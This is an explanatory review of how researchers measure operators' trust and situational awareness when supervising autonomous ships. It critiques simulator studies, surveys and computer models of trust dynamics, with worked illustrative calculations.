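# Human–AI trust and situational awareness in autonomous ship systems: what simulation studies can and cannot establish

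## What the operator of an autonomous ship does, and how trust and awareness are measured

An autonomous ship, or maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), is a ship that can to some degree operate without human action, with or without a crew aboard. Its computers combine radar, camera images, satellite positions and the identification signals that other ships broadcast to plan a route and steer around traffic. People supervise the automation from the ship's bridge or from a remote operation centre, a room ashore where operators monitor ships and can take control of them. They have to notice when the automation is about to do something wrong, and act in time. Whether they do depends a good deal on how far they trust the system and how well they understand what is happening around the ship. Researchers cannot observe either directly, so a study's result depends heavily on how they choose to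 measure them.

### A crossing encounter

In an ordinary encounter in open water and clear weather, an autonomous cargo ship heads north at 12 knots. A second ship, also under engine power, heads west at 12 knots off the first ship's starboard (right-hand) bow. Both are 4 nautical miles from the point where their tracks cross, so both will reach it in 20 minutes. From the autonomous ship, the other vessel stays on the same compass bearing, north-east, while the distance between them shrinks from about 5.7 nautical miles to zero.

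The international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs), which the US ocean agency NOAA prints in *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, determine which ship must give way. There is a risk of collision if the other ship's compass bearing does not appreciably change, and mariners in doubt must assume there is one. When two power-driven ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way. Here, the autonomous ship must give way. It must act early, avoid crossing ahead of the other ship if circumstances allow, and make any turn large enough to be seen from the other ship by eye or on radar. The natural manoeuvre is one clear turn to starboard to pass behind the other ship.

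The westbound ship is the stand-on ship, so she keeps her course and speed. She may manoeuvre on her own once it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not acting properly. She must do so once the two are so close that the give-way ship alone can no longer prevent a collision. The COLREGs give no distance or time for any of these thresholds. An experimenter who scores an operator's intervention as "late" must therefore choose a limit, and reasonable choices can differ.

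### The job at four degrees of autonomy

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. The review *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions* (Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) begins by describing them. The operator's role in the crossing changes with each degree.

| Degree | The ship | The operator's job in the crossing |
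|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated processes and decision support, with seafarers aboard who operate the ship | An officer on the bridge reads the turn that the system proposes, checks it against the radar and the view outside, and accepts, changes or ignores it |
| 2 | Remote control from another location, with seafarers aboard | An operator ashore orders the turn, working from camera and radar pictures; people aboard can look out of the window and help |
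| 3 | Remote control from another location, with nobody aboard | An operator ashore orders the turn, and nobody on the ship can step in if the link fails |
| 4 | The ship's operating system decides and acts by itself | An operator ashore watches the ship choose and make its turn, and takes control if something looks wrong |

In the first row, decision support means a system that proposes a manoeuvre or route and leaves the choice to a person. The fourth row covers fully autonomous ships. The IMO's description of these ships mentions no operator, but *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) notes that people still monitor and support them, usually from shore.

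A ship's degree of autonomy can also change during a voyage. Song and colleagues note that one vessel may cross the open sea with hardly any human intervention and then need close oversight as it approaches port. IMO's 2026 *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* defines "modes of operation" but does not define the degrees.

For experiments on trust, a more useful distinction is the one Zhang and colleagues draw between remote control, in which the operator steers in real time, and remote supervision, in which the operator watches and intervenes only when necessary. Some supervisors assess the situation continuously and decide whether to step in, while others stand by until the system requests intervention. In a handover, the system detects a problem and passes control to the operator, who therefore knows that something is wrong. In a takeover, the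 operator detects the problem and takes control, possibly without any alarm.

Under a scheme described in the same review, the crossing can go five ways when an operator supervises the system. The system may detect the westbound ship and propose a turn, which the operator approves. The operator may instead reject the proposed turn and steer by hand. The system may detect the ship but find no solution, leaving the manoeuvre to the operator. It may miss the ship while the operator sees it, or both may miss it. An operator who reads only the system's messages cannot respond to a ship the system has missed, and has little basis for rejecting a bad proposal.

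### What situational awareness means on a ship

The usual account of situational awareness is the engineer Mica Endsley's 1995 model, which has three levels. At Level 1, the operator perceives what is around the ship, such as a vessel 5.7 miles to the north-east. At Level 2, the operator understands that the vessel's steady bearing means there is a risk of collision, and that the autonomous ship must give way. At Level 3, the operator foresees what comes next, which here is a collision in 20 minutes unless one of the ships turns.

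An operator needs to know all this about the sea and much the same about the system, including whether it has detected the other ship, whether it has determined that it must give way, and when it will turn. An operator can understand the traffic correctly and still be unable to tell, ten minutes before the ship reaches the crossing point, whether the system is about to turn or has not detected the other ship.

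Some researchers doubt that situation awareness is a single thing. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, cites Sarter and Woods's objection that it is "just a label for a variety of cognitive processing activities". Others attribute awareness to the whole system of people, tools and displays. That view has some merit in a remote operation centre, where one person may follow the alarms while a colleague watches the chart. Experimenters can still use the three levels to write questions with right and wrong answers. The maritime literature also uses the term for machines. Song and colleagues apply it to autonomous agents as well as seafarers, so a paper on improving a ship's "situational awareness" may be about sensors rather than people.

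### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent may be a person or, as here, a machine. Vulnerability matters for research because someone who watches a recorded manoeuvre is hardly vulnerable to its outcome.

Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the system in control or following its advice. In Lee and See's model, the operator's beliefs about the system shape trust, which is an attitude. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the operator acts on that intention if circumstances permit. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all prevent the operator from doing so.

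Suppose the autonomous ship is ten minutes from the crossing point and 2.8 miles from the other vessel, and has not yet turned. One operator leaves the system alone because she expects it to turn. A second expects it to fail but does nothing because he is busy on the radio with another ship. A third trusts the system but takes control because company instructions require it inside 3 miles. A researcher who inferred trust from the control log alone would misjudge the second and third operators.

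Not all studies use these terms in the same way. Song and colleagues define human trust in autonomous ships as a belief about what the system can do, whereas Lee and See place such beliefs before trust in their sequence.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs in the situation at hand. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, which can lead to misuse, meaning that operators rely on the system when they should not. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, and it can lead to disuse, in which people reject automation that would have helped them. For example, a system might make a proper turn in 99 of 100 crossings in clear weather but in only 70 of 100 in heavy rain, when its radar loses small boats. An operator who only glances at it occasionally may be well calibrated in clear weather but overtrusts it in heavy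 rain. An operator who takes the controls at every crossing in clear weather distrusts it. This is also risky, because a manual correction during a turn already under way can produce the series of small course changes that mariners should avoid under the COLREGs.

Lee and See also distinguish between the resolution and specificity of trust. Resolution is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes. An operator with poor resolution trusts the system almost as much in rain as in clear weather, even though it performs worse in rain. Specificity is whether the operator's trust is in a particular function, such as detecting small boats, or in the system as a whole. A single overall trust score doesn't measure resolution or specificity.

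### How researchers measure trust

Most of the studies on this question that Zhang and colleagues discuss use questionnaires. In a well-known one, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, participants rate twelve statements from 1 to 7. Some statements express confidence in the system and others suspicion of it. Questionnaires are inexpensive, and participants report their attitude directly. But a participant who fills one in after a 40-minute run gives one score for the whole run, which doesn't show when trust collapsed or recovered. The score also has no common unit with the system's performance, so nobody can say whether 5 out of 7 is the right amount of trust in a system that handles 70 crossings in 100. Researchers can check whether ratings fall when performance falls, but this tests only the resolution of trust, not whether its level is correct.

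Observing when operators intervene avoids that difficulty because it records their reliance on the system. One study in Zhang and colleagues' review combined logs of when, why and how operators switched to manual control with interviews and ratings afterwards. The review also describes scoring operators' decisions using signal detection theory, a method for analysing how well people tell two kinds of event apart. Stepping in when the system is failing is a hit, and not stepping in is a miss. Stepping in when the system is coping is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection.

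Separate counts of missed failures and needless interventions matter more than the total number of correct choices. Suppose the system mishandles four of 20 crossings. An operator who never intervenes makes the right choice in 16 crossings (80%) but misses every failure. That total is close to the 17 (85%) for an operator who catches three of the four failures and intervenes needlessly twice. If the system never fails during the experiment, an operator who overtrusts it and one whose trust is well calibrated may behave identically, in which case researchers cannot tell them apart.

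### How researchers measure awareness

*Situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT)* (Endsley, 1988) introduced the field's best-known test. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unpredictable moment, asks the operator factual questions about the situation, and compares the answers with what was true in the simulation. In the crossing, the questions might be where the nearest ship is, which of the two ships must give way, and where the other ship will be in five minutes.

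*Measuring Situation Awareness* finds better evidence for SAGAT than for its rivals. The review reports a 2021 meta-analysis by Endsley of 152 studies, in which SAGAT detected an expected difference between conditions 85.5% of the time. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that used it as intended, with real freezes, adequate samples and separate analysis of levels or questions. These numbers deserve some caution because Endsley invented the test and the calculation assumes that the differences researchers expected were real. The wider evidence on awareness measures also comes mostly from other professions. Of the 38 tools in the review, researchers had used 26 with healthcare staff, nine with pilots and six with drivers.

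SAGAT requires a task that the experimenter can freeze, which mostly confines it to simulators. It measures awareness only at those moments, and researchers must decide in advance which facts an operator ought to know. Reviewers disagree about whether the freezes disturb the work. Endsley's meta-analysis found no harm in any of the 11 studies that checked, but according to another review, freezes may affect performance and alter the awareness they are meant to measure. Another method asks questions while the task continues, but it detected expected differences in only 64% of cases and worsened performance or workload in six of 15 studies.

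The simplest method is to ask people how aware they were. Most studies that compared the common self-rating scale with factual questions found no significant correlation between them. To rate their own awareness accurately, people would have to know what they had missed. An operator who has followed the westbound ship closely but overlooked a fishing boat behind it will feel fully informed. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect confidence and workload. People whose run ended safely also tend to rate their awareness higher.

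Workload is distinct from awareness, and researchers need to measure both. *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024) reports that among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose.

Eye tracking continuously records where people look without interrupting their task. It can show that an operator's gaze never reached the part of the radar screen where the other ship was, but not whether an operator who did look there understood what the steady bearing meant. It therefore provides some evidence about level 1 awareness but little about levels 2 and 3. Of ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant of it, only four found a significant correlation between the two. Lighting, workload and emotion also affect the readings.

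### Four kinds of evidence

Computer models represent trust or awareness as quantities that change by stated rules. A modeller can run the crossing thousands of times to see what happens if, for example, each failure cuts trust by more than each success restores it. The result follows from those rules, and whether it also holds for operators depends on whether anyone fitted the model to human data or tested it against them.

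Surveys with still images show officers a chart or a picture of an encounter and ask what they would do, or how far they would trust the system. They can reach many experienced mariners cheaply. But respondents see only what was selected for the picture, and nothing moves while they think. These surveys can support claims about judgement and preference, but they are a poor test of whether an officer would have noticed the other ship.

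Simulator experiments use anything from a desktop screen to a full-mission simulator, which is a replica of a ship's bridge with working instruments and a simulated view. Researchers can give every participant the same failure at the same moment, and if they assign participants to conditions at random, they can attribute differences in behaviour to whatever they varied. But participants know that nobody is in danger, and they probably expect something to go wrong before the session ends. Researchers therefore need separate evidence of how closely behaviour in the simulator matches behaviour at sea.

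Control logs, accident investigations and other records of real operations show how people act when the stakes are real. But nobody set the conditions or paused the operation to question the crew, so an investigator often has to infer what they believed from what they did. Such records can establish that a kind of failure happens, but seldom how often, because uneventful watches leave little evidence of what the operator was thinking.

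The conclusions a study can support depend on what the researchers varied, what they measured and whom they tested. In a hypothetical experiment, 30 navigation students supervise ten simulated crossings, and a randomly chosen half see the system's planned route. If those students rate their trust in the system higher, that is evidence that the display raises students' stated trust in the system during crossings of this kind. The researchers would need a record of interventions to claim that the students also relied on the system more, and crossings in which the system made mistakes to claim that they relied on it more wisely.

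## Trust ratings from officers who watched an autonomous ship avoid a collision

In *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance*, Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) had 26 seafarers watch a crossing much like the one described above and rate how much they trusted the autonomous ship. The ship, a 225-metre bulk carrier, was heading east at 10.5 knots in open sea. A 190-metre container ship heading north at 12 knots approached from starboard, so the bulk carrier had to give way.

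### Four versions of one encounter

Each seafarer watched the encounter four times in a session of about 30 minutes. In the first phase, the autonomous ship turned right in one run and left in the other. In the second phase, after a break, it turned right in both runs, once early and once at the last feasible moment. Within each phase, one group saw the two runs in one order and another group saw them in reverse. The container ship kept its course and speed every time, and no run ended in a collision.

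| Run | Phase | Distance at which the turn began | Time left before a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard right turn | First | 1 nautical mile | Just under 4 minutes |
| Left turn | First | 1 nautical mile | Just under 4 minutes |
| Early right turn | Second | 2 nautical miles | About 7.5 minutes |
| Last-moment right turn | Second | 0.5 nautical miles | About 2 minutes |

The times assume that the distances are those between the two ships, which were closing at about 16 knots. Given these times, the word "standard" seems debatable. The COLREGs set no distance for the turn, and an officer who prefers to act early could see the standard turn as late and the early one as proper.

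An experienced operator steered the bulk carrier from behind the scenes, following set rules, while the experimenters told participants that the ship was autonomous. This "Wizard of Oz" set-up ensures that the ship makes exactly the manoeuvre the experiment calls for. But Song and colleagues report no check on whether participants believed the ship was autonomous, and no one watched the same turns by a ship described as crewed. An officer who dislikes a left turn by a computer might dislike it just as much from a second mate, so we can't tell from the ratings how much of any distrust was due to autonomy.

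It is also unclear what the participants watched. Song and colleagues describe a full simulator with radar and electronic charts, but also "simulated navigation videos" embedded in an online questionnaire. If participants watched recordings, they all saw the same thing, which helps the comparison, but they could not have changed the radar range or looked more closely at the other ship, as an officer on watch would.

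After each run, participants rated their trust at five stages: the start, routine navigation, the decision to avoid the other ship, the manoeuvre itself and the end. They also answered five questions about the ship, including how predictable it was and how much it behaved like a well-trained human operator.

### A small dip and a clear preference

The average ratings for the five stages ranged from 3.62 to 3.94 on a 7-point scale, all slightly below the midpoint of 4. Trust rose a little during routine navigation, fell when the ship decided what to do, stayed low while it turned and partly recovered by the end. The differences between stages were statistically significant overall (p = 0.024). Trust was significantly lower during both the decision and the manoeuvre than at either of the earlier stages.

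The fall in trust seems too small to call sharp, as Song and colleagues do, because the highest and lowest averages are only 0.32 points apart and individual ratings typically varied by about 1.5 points around each average. Differences between officers were much larger. In the statistical model, the stage, the manoeuvre and the officers' backgrounds together explained 34% of the variation in ratings. That rose to 77% when the model also allowed each officer a generally higher or lower level of trust. Most of the difference in trust between officers came from factors the researchers had not measured.

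The clearest result is that participants trusted the autonomous bulk carrier more when it made the standard right turn than when it turned left (p < 0.001), even though both turns avoided the collision. They evidently cared how it avoided the collision, which is sensible because a left turn might fail if the other ship also manoeuvres. The container ship in the simulator always held its course, but a real officer on its bridge might have started a manoeuvre, expecting the bulk carrier to pass behind.

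Evidence from working ships is consistent with this. Aalberg's doctoral thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), combined fieldwork on highly automated Norwegian car ferries with a survey of 2,016 bridge officers. Officers generally trusted the automation they already had, and that trust depended on seeing the system perform in line with what they regard as "good seamanship". The thesis also examined attitudes towards future ships, and found the most professionally committed officers especially mistrustful. The article *Does it do the same as we would?* (2024) likewise links seafarers' trust to a comparison between the system's conduct and their own. Those seafarers could make the comparison through hands-on experience, whereas Song's participants could only watch.

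Navigators also seem to judge the ships they meet by whether they follow the rules. In the simulator experiment *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, participants handled their own ship and all judged the other vessel to be breaking the rules. In later interviews, they commonly reported low trust in it. So the preference for rule-following is probably not limited to Song's 26 volunteers, though its strength in their ratings may not be typical.

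### Ratings given from memory

It is harder to establish whether trust fell when the ship made its decision. The runs with the standard right turn and the left turn were identical until the ship turned. If the ratings had followed events, they should have been about equal for the start and for routine navigation, and then diverged between the two runs. Statistically, this would appear as an interaction between stage and condition, meaning that the pattern across stages differs from one kind of run to another. Song and colleagues found no significant interaction (p = 0.725).

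Twenty-six participants may have been too few to reveal it. Participants may also have marked down the whole run once they knew how it ended. For example, an officer who would have given the ship a 5 during routine navigation might give that stretch a 4 on a questionnaire a few minutes later, after watching it turn left. Song and colleagues acknowledge that ratings made from memory may miss changes in trust during critical events. The ratings for the decision and the manoeuvre were also very highly correlated (0.90), so participants hardly distinguished between the two stages.

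The dip in trust may still be real, since officers would naturally feel less sure of the ship during the only part of the run in which it could make a mistake. But the same curve could appear if officers were reporting, in hindsight, where they think a watchkeeper ought to have been worried. Asking for a rating during the run would help to distinguish these explanations, but it would also interrupt the run.

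### Timing, age and the number of participants

Song and colleagues conclude that turning too early or too late reduced trust. The average ratings fit this, but the researchers report a test for only one pair of individual conditions, the standard right turn and the left turn. The order of the runs may also have affected the ratings. The early and last-moment turns always came in the second phase, after participants had twice watched the autonomous ship avoid the container ship, once by turning the wrong way. By then participants may have grown used to the ship or become suspicious of it. The researchers found no significant effect of order within each phase, but their conclusion depends on comparing turns across phases, which that check doesn't cover.

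The last-moment run is also somewhat unrealistic because the container ship took no avoiding action. With about two minutes left, the COLREGs would have allowed it to manoeuvre and might soon have required it to.

Song and colleagues are inconsistent about the number of participants. Their table of experimental groups lists 20 people in each of two groups per phase, which makes 40, but everything else in the paper fits 26. For instance, the percentages for rank work out to exactly four captains, eight first officers, eight second officers, two third officers and four pilots. The 20s may be left over from a plan for a larger experiment. The number would be easier to confirm if the statistical results included degrees of freedom, which reflect how much data went into each test. Song and colleagues offer the data on request. Song (2025) has also deposited scripts for modelling trust in *Data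 and code underlying chapters 3-5 of the PhD thesis*, but the description of the deposit doesn't mention participants' individual ratings.

The claims about age are even weaker. According to the paper, trust fell more steeply among participants under 30, while those over 40 gave higher and steadier ratings. But participants were aged 29 to 55, so everyone in the "under 30" group must have been 29, and most of the sample was between 30 and 35. The interaction between age and stage was highly significant (p < 0.001), but this is weak evidence if only a few people produced it.

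Similar doubts apply to the finding that people with less than five years' experience had high and stable trust, since there were only five of them. That finding is also hard to reconcile with the age result, because the youngest officers are often the least experienced. The "notable decline" among participants from special-purpose ships is based on three people.

Song and colleagues' conclusion that trust has two parts, the system's competence and the safety of the situation, may also owe something to the wording of the questionnaire. They reached it because answers to the safety question didn't vary with answers to the other four. Those four asked about good qualities, such as how far one could count on the ship to avoid collisions, while the safety question asked how *unsafe* participants felt. People who tick the same side of the scale throughout, or misread a reversed question, will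 produce a separate "safety" factor even if they have only one opinion. The researchers then built both parts into a Bayesian network, a computer model of how trust at one stage depends on trust at the stage before.

### A survey with an assistant that was never wrong

Song's participants saw a ship act without learning why. In a survey run from Antwerp, mariners received a reason for each recommendation but saw no moving ships. *From Sea to System* (Jirak, Maes and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's design, and *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (Jirak and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The system was a decision-support tool, which was called a "maritime assistant" in the survey so that mentioning AI would not put people off.

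Respondents imagined themselves as the master of a ship whose officer had called them late to an unclear close encounter. They looked at four still images from a chart display and a display of ship identification signals, and wrote down what they noticed, what worried them and what they would do. Then they saw the images again with the assistant's decision and a score for how much the ship's speed and rudder had influenced it. The first scene was a simple encounter, and the second had four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy. After each scene, respondents rated their trust on a 5-point scale, using a shortened version of the questionnaire by Jian and colleagues described earlier.

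Jirak and colleagues recruited participants through the Antwerp Maritime Academy and its alumni network between December 2025 and April 2026. Of the 166 people who opened the survey, 66 completed it. Most of those who left did so within ten minutes, and the researchers suspect that the still images failed to hold their attention. The mariners who stayed may well have been more interested in autonomous ship systems than those who left. About half of the 66 were captains or officers of the watch, and the sample also included students.

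These respondents tended to disagree with statements that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, and were neutral on statements that expressed confidence in it. Their trust did not differ significantly between the simple and the crowded scene (p = 0.936), or by age or sea experience within either scene, although the age difference was close to significance in the crowded one (p = 0.062). This result does not support the age differences in Song's experiment, but the two studies asked about different systems and neither had many people in each age group.

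Jirak and colleagues mistakenly write that they reversed the scores for statements 6 to 11 so that high numbers would mean high trust. Those statements already express confidence, so they would have needed to reverse the other five. This probably doesn't affect the comparison between scenes, because reversing either set gives high scores the same meaning on every statement, and the answers were highly consistent with one another.

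A non-significant result (p = 0.936) in 66 people can't establish that crowded traffic leaves trust unchanged. There was also little reason for trust to fall, since the assistant gave the correct decision in both scenes and the researchers deliberately included no misleading advice. Respondents tended to disagree that they had changed their plans after seeing the assistant's output, but they had mostly reached the expected answers by themselves, so they had little reason to change them when the assistant agreed.

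### Why these ratings cannot show calibration

To test whether trust matches performance, researchers need a system whose performance varies. Neither study had such a system, because the Antwerp assistant was always right and the ship in Song's experiment avoided every collision, varying only in how it did so.

One officer might accept anything the Antwerp assistant proposed, while another might check each proposal against the chart before agreeing. Both could give it 4 out of 5 in both scenes. They would respond differently only if the assistant overlooked the fishing boat, which never happened.

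The left turn in Song's experiment comes closest to a lapse in performance. The lower ratings show that officers noticed the difference and cared about it, which is some evidence of what Lee and See call resolution. They don't show that the officers trusted the ship the right amount. The ship deserved the same score for both turns if performance means avoiding collisions. It deserved a lower score for turning left if performance also means behaving in a way that other ships can anticipate, but nobody can say how much lower.

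The participants also had nothing at stake and could not intervene. Song and colleagues describe low trust as involving more frequent manual checks, but their participants could not take control or suffer a collision. The Antwerp respondents could say that they would override the assistant, but they had no ship to steer. Researchers who record interventions during an experiment can at least compare participants' answers with their actions.

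### Fears of over-reliance and lost skill

The Antwerp survey is more informative where respondents wrote in their own words. They thought the assistant could save time, help an officer build a picture of the traffic and give young officers confidence. Their technical objections were that sensors might fail, that someone might jam or fake the satellite positions, and that an assistant that copes with one encounter might not cope with a sequence of them. Despite this last doubt, trust scores were much the same for the crowded scene as for the simple one. Respondents could evidently imagine the assistant failing in heavy traffic, but the survey never showed them an example.

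Other objections concerned the effect on officers. One respondent feared that the officer of the watch "would stop thinking by himself", and another wrote that junior officers would "no longer learn to judge traffic situations". Jirak and colleagues report these objections as themes with sample quotations and don't say how many people raised each one, so the survey can't show how common these worries were, even among its 66 respondents.

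Aalberg and his colleague Trond Kongsvik found the same worry in a much larger group when they analysed open answers from 1,009 Norwegian captains and mates about the safety of automated and autonomous ships. The officers' concerns fell under twelve headings, including reliability, emergencies, crewing and the loss of competence and alertness, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026). Aalberg was surprised by how many officers worried most about their own skills. One officer wrote, "Crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything."

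The Norwegian answers make it unlikely that the Antwerp comments came only from a few unusually anxious alumni. Still, both sets of responses are predictions and impressions. An officer who says that crews are becoming lazy may have seen this on many watches, or may be repeating a common complaint about younger colleagues. To find out whether automation makes officers less attentive, researchers have to test what officers notice while it is running.

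## Computer models of how trust rises and falls

The officers in Song's study spent about half an hour with a ship that avoided every collision. An operator ashore might supervise ships for months, during which the ships perform well for long stretches and occasionally have a fault. Following many operators for that long would be slow and expensive, but a computer model can simulate the same months in seconds.

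### A model in which trust accumulates

Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, modelled how trust rises and falls in people who supervise autonomous ships. They used system dynamics, a method for simulating quantities, called stocks, and the flows that fill or drain them. If trust is the stock, good performance adds to it and faults drain it.

A stock rises whenever more flows in than out. Sterman, in *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, notes that even highly educated adults often get this wrong because they expect a system's output to move in step with its input. An operator's trust can keep rising while faults become more common, as long as good experiences add more trust than faults remove.

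Poornikoo and colleagues object that much earlier research treats trust as a one-way effect. Their model has feedback loops, in which trust also influences later events. For example, an operator who trusts the ship leaves it in control, sees it deal with more traffic and comes to trust it more. The same loop can lower trust if an operator who distrusts the ship takes over so often that she rarely sees it succeed.

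In the simulations, whether trust grew and operators used the automation effectively also depended heavily on their initial trust and on how well the system's performance matched their expectations. If a system handles 90 of 100 crossings, for example, an officer who expected 99 could come to trust it less, while one who expected 80 could come to trust it more.

In the simulations, trust also fell more after an early fault than after a later fault of the same size. If real operators respond this way, a company would benefit from introducing a new system in waters where it is unlikely to fail in its first weeks.

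### The test with 30 participants

Poornikoo and colleagues tested one segment of the model in an experiment in which thirty people supervised autonomous ships and the automation malfunctioned. Participants' trust in the automation and their sense of its reliability both fell significantly afterwards, and the researchers also report a decline in monitoring strategy. Song and colleagues contrast their own stage-by-stage ratings with the experiment's real-time measurement, which should depend less on memory.

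Poornikoo and colleagues conclude that the results validated the model, but this seems too strong. Almost any model of trust would predict that trust falls after a malfunction, including a model in which timing makes no difference. The result about early and late faults comes from the simulation, and testing it on people would require giving the same fault to some participants early and to others late.

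### One fault, early or late: an illustration

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the answer depends on the rules. Suppose trust runs from 0 to 100 and starts at 60. Each time the ship handles an encounter properly, trust closes 10% of the gap to 100. Each fault removes 30% of whatever trust there is. This is a version of a simple equation that appears in *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024):

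Trust(t) = φ₁ × Trust(t−1) + A₁ × Performance(t)

φ₁ is the share of earlier trust that carries over, and A₁ is the weight on current performance. If performance is scored 100 for a success and 0 for a fault, the invented rates give φ₁ = 0.9 and A₁ = 0.1 after a success, and φ₁ = 0.7 after a fault. The operator watches 20 encounters, with a single fault in either the third or the eighteenth.

| | Fault in encounter 3 | Fault in encounter 18 |
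|---|---|---|
| Trust just before the fault | 67.6 | 93.3 |
| Trust just after the fault | 47.3 | 65.3 |
| Immediate loss | 20.3 | 28.0 |
| Trust after encounter 20 | 91.2 | 71.9 |
| Average shortfall over 20 encounters, compared with no fault | 10.0 | 3.9 |

With these rates, the late fault lowers trust more when it happens, because a fault removes a fixed percentage of trust and the operator has more trust by then. It also leaves the operator with less trust at the end. The early fault is worse only on average over the 20 encounters, because trust stays below its fault-free path for longer. These calculations use no empirical data.

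Adding a feedback loop to the model makes the early fault much more damaging than the late one. In this version, whenever trust drops below 50, the operator steers by hand and learns nothing more about the system. The early fault lowers trust to 47.3, where it stays. The late fault lowers it only to 65.3, so the operator keeps using the system and trust ends at 71.9, as before.

But if the operator gives up on the system only when trust falls below 45, trust recovers to 91.2 after the early fault. It also recovers if the cut-off stays at 50 and trust starts at 80 instead of 60, because the early fault then lowers trust only to 58.7.

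Poornikoo and colleagues' result about early faults may well be right, but a modeller can get either answer from plausible rules. To decide which answer is right, researchers would need to measure how fast operators' trust falls and recovers, and at what point operators stop using the system. They would also need to know whether operators who steer by hand still watch what the system proposes, since watching it could restore their trust.

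### What experiments show about the rates

Studies outside shipping support the assumption that trust falls faster than it rises. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a process with an aid that identified faults. Groups differed in how long they used the aid before it failed, and in whether this was its first or second failure. Failures affected trust more strongly than correct recommendations did. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), an experiment with 75 people over 40 trials, is part of a line of work dating from the early 1990s that has repeatedly found the same asymmetry. The same researchers and their colleagues also describe how an average person's trust tends to stabilize with repeated use of the same automation.

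People differ, however, in how their trust changes. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people direct a formation of simulated robots that searched for survivors. They fitted a model that allowed trust to respond differently to good and bad performance, then grouped people with similar responses. They classed about 59% as ambivalent, 33% as pessimistic and 8% as optimistic. A single pair of rates, like the 10% and 30% above, may therefore describe few operators.

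Total losses of trust can be smaller than total gains even when a model gives bad events more weight than good ones. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), a bad event had 1.5 times the effect of a good one, yet total losses were only 0.31 times total gains. The paper's explanation is that reliable robots seldom fail. This makes sense for robots that succeed 90% of the time, but not for those that succeed 30%. If only successes and failures affected trust, seven failures for every three successes would produce losses 3.5 times the gains, but the simulation's losses for these robots were 0.53 times the gains. Some other rule must have been adding trust or limiting its loss.

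*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) also provides some evidence on timing, from human participants. The same outcome changed their trust in a robot more when it came earlier. The paper connects this with the "primacy effect", a tendency to give a performer more credit for early successes. This gives some support to Poornikoo and colleagues' result, but a robot's early success is very different from an early fault in a ship's collision avoidance.

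### Song's Bayesian network

Song and colleagues modelled trust over a single encounter rather than a long series. Their model is a Bayesian network, which is a set of linked probability tables. It classes trust at each of the encounter's five stages as low (a rating of 1 or 2), medium (3 to 5) or high (6 or 7). Each table gives the probability of each level, based on the level at the previous stage and sometimes on other factors.

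Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20% of officers have high trust during routine navigation, 60% medium and 20% low. Suppose also that when the ship decides what to do, the chance of high trust is 70% for officers who started with high trust, 20% for those who started with medium and 5% for those who started with low. The network multiplies each group's share by its chance of high trust and adds the results, so the overall chance of high trust at the decision is 14% + 12% + 1% = 27%. It then uses the result to work out trust during the manoeuvre, and so on to the end.

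The tables don't record how an officer reached the current level of trust. If two officers both have medium trust and judge the ship the same way, the model makes the same predictions for both, even if one was alarmed by the decision and then reassured by the manoeuvre while the other was never alarmed. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this simplification may miss long-term influences.

The researchers assumed, by judgement, that the ship turns right in 75% of encounters and left in 25%, and that its timing is standard in 70%, early in 15% and last-moment in 15%. These figures don't affect the network's results for a particular manoeuvre, such as a standard right turn, but they do affect its averages over all manoeuvres. The network's mix of ages comes from industry statistics, in which 55% of officers are over 40. More than half the weight in those averages therefore falls on an age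 group with few people in the sample.

Most of the remaining tables had to be filled in from the participants' answers. Twenty-six people each rated four runs, giving at most 104 sets of ratings, and the four sets from one person are not independent.

| Stage | What trust depends on | Combinations | Data available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Age, experience and type of ship | 27 | 26 people |
| Routine navigation | Trust at the start | 3 | Up to 104 sets |
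| Decision | Trust in routine navigation, direction and timing of the turn | 18 | Up to 104 sets, with none for 6 combinations |
| Manoeuvre | Trust at the decision | 3 | Up to 104 sets |
| End | Trust during the manoeuvre, perceived competence and perceived safety | 27 | Up to 104 sets |

Each combination needs its own probabilities of low, medium and high trust. The shortage of data is worst in the table for trust at the start. Only three participants came from special-purpose ships and six from tankers, but each of these ship types has nine combinations of age and experience. Even if no two of these officers shared a combination, at least nine of the table's 27 combinations would be empty. Many of the others can have only one or two people.

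At the decision stage, six combinations have no data because nobody watched the ship turn left early or at the last moment. These combinations make up 7.5% of the network's encounters, given the proportions that Song and colleagues chose, and their probabilities can only come from an assumption. The final stage has about four sets of ratings per combination if the ratings are spread evenly, but they probably cluster around medium, which would leave some combinations with fewer.

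Grouping the ratings into three levels also loses much of what the experiment measured. The average ratings for all five stages fall well within the medium level. An officer whose rating drops from 5 to 3 stays at medium, while a smaller drop from 3 to 2 changes the officer's level.

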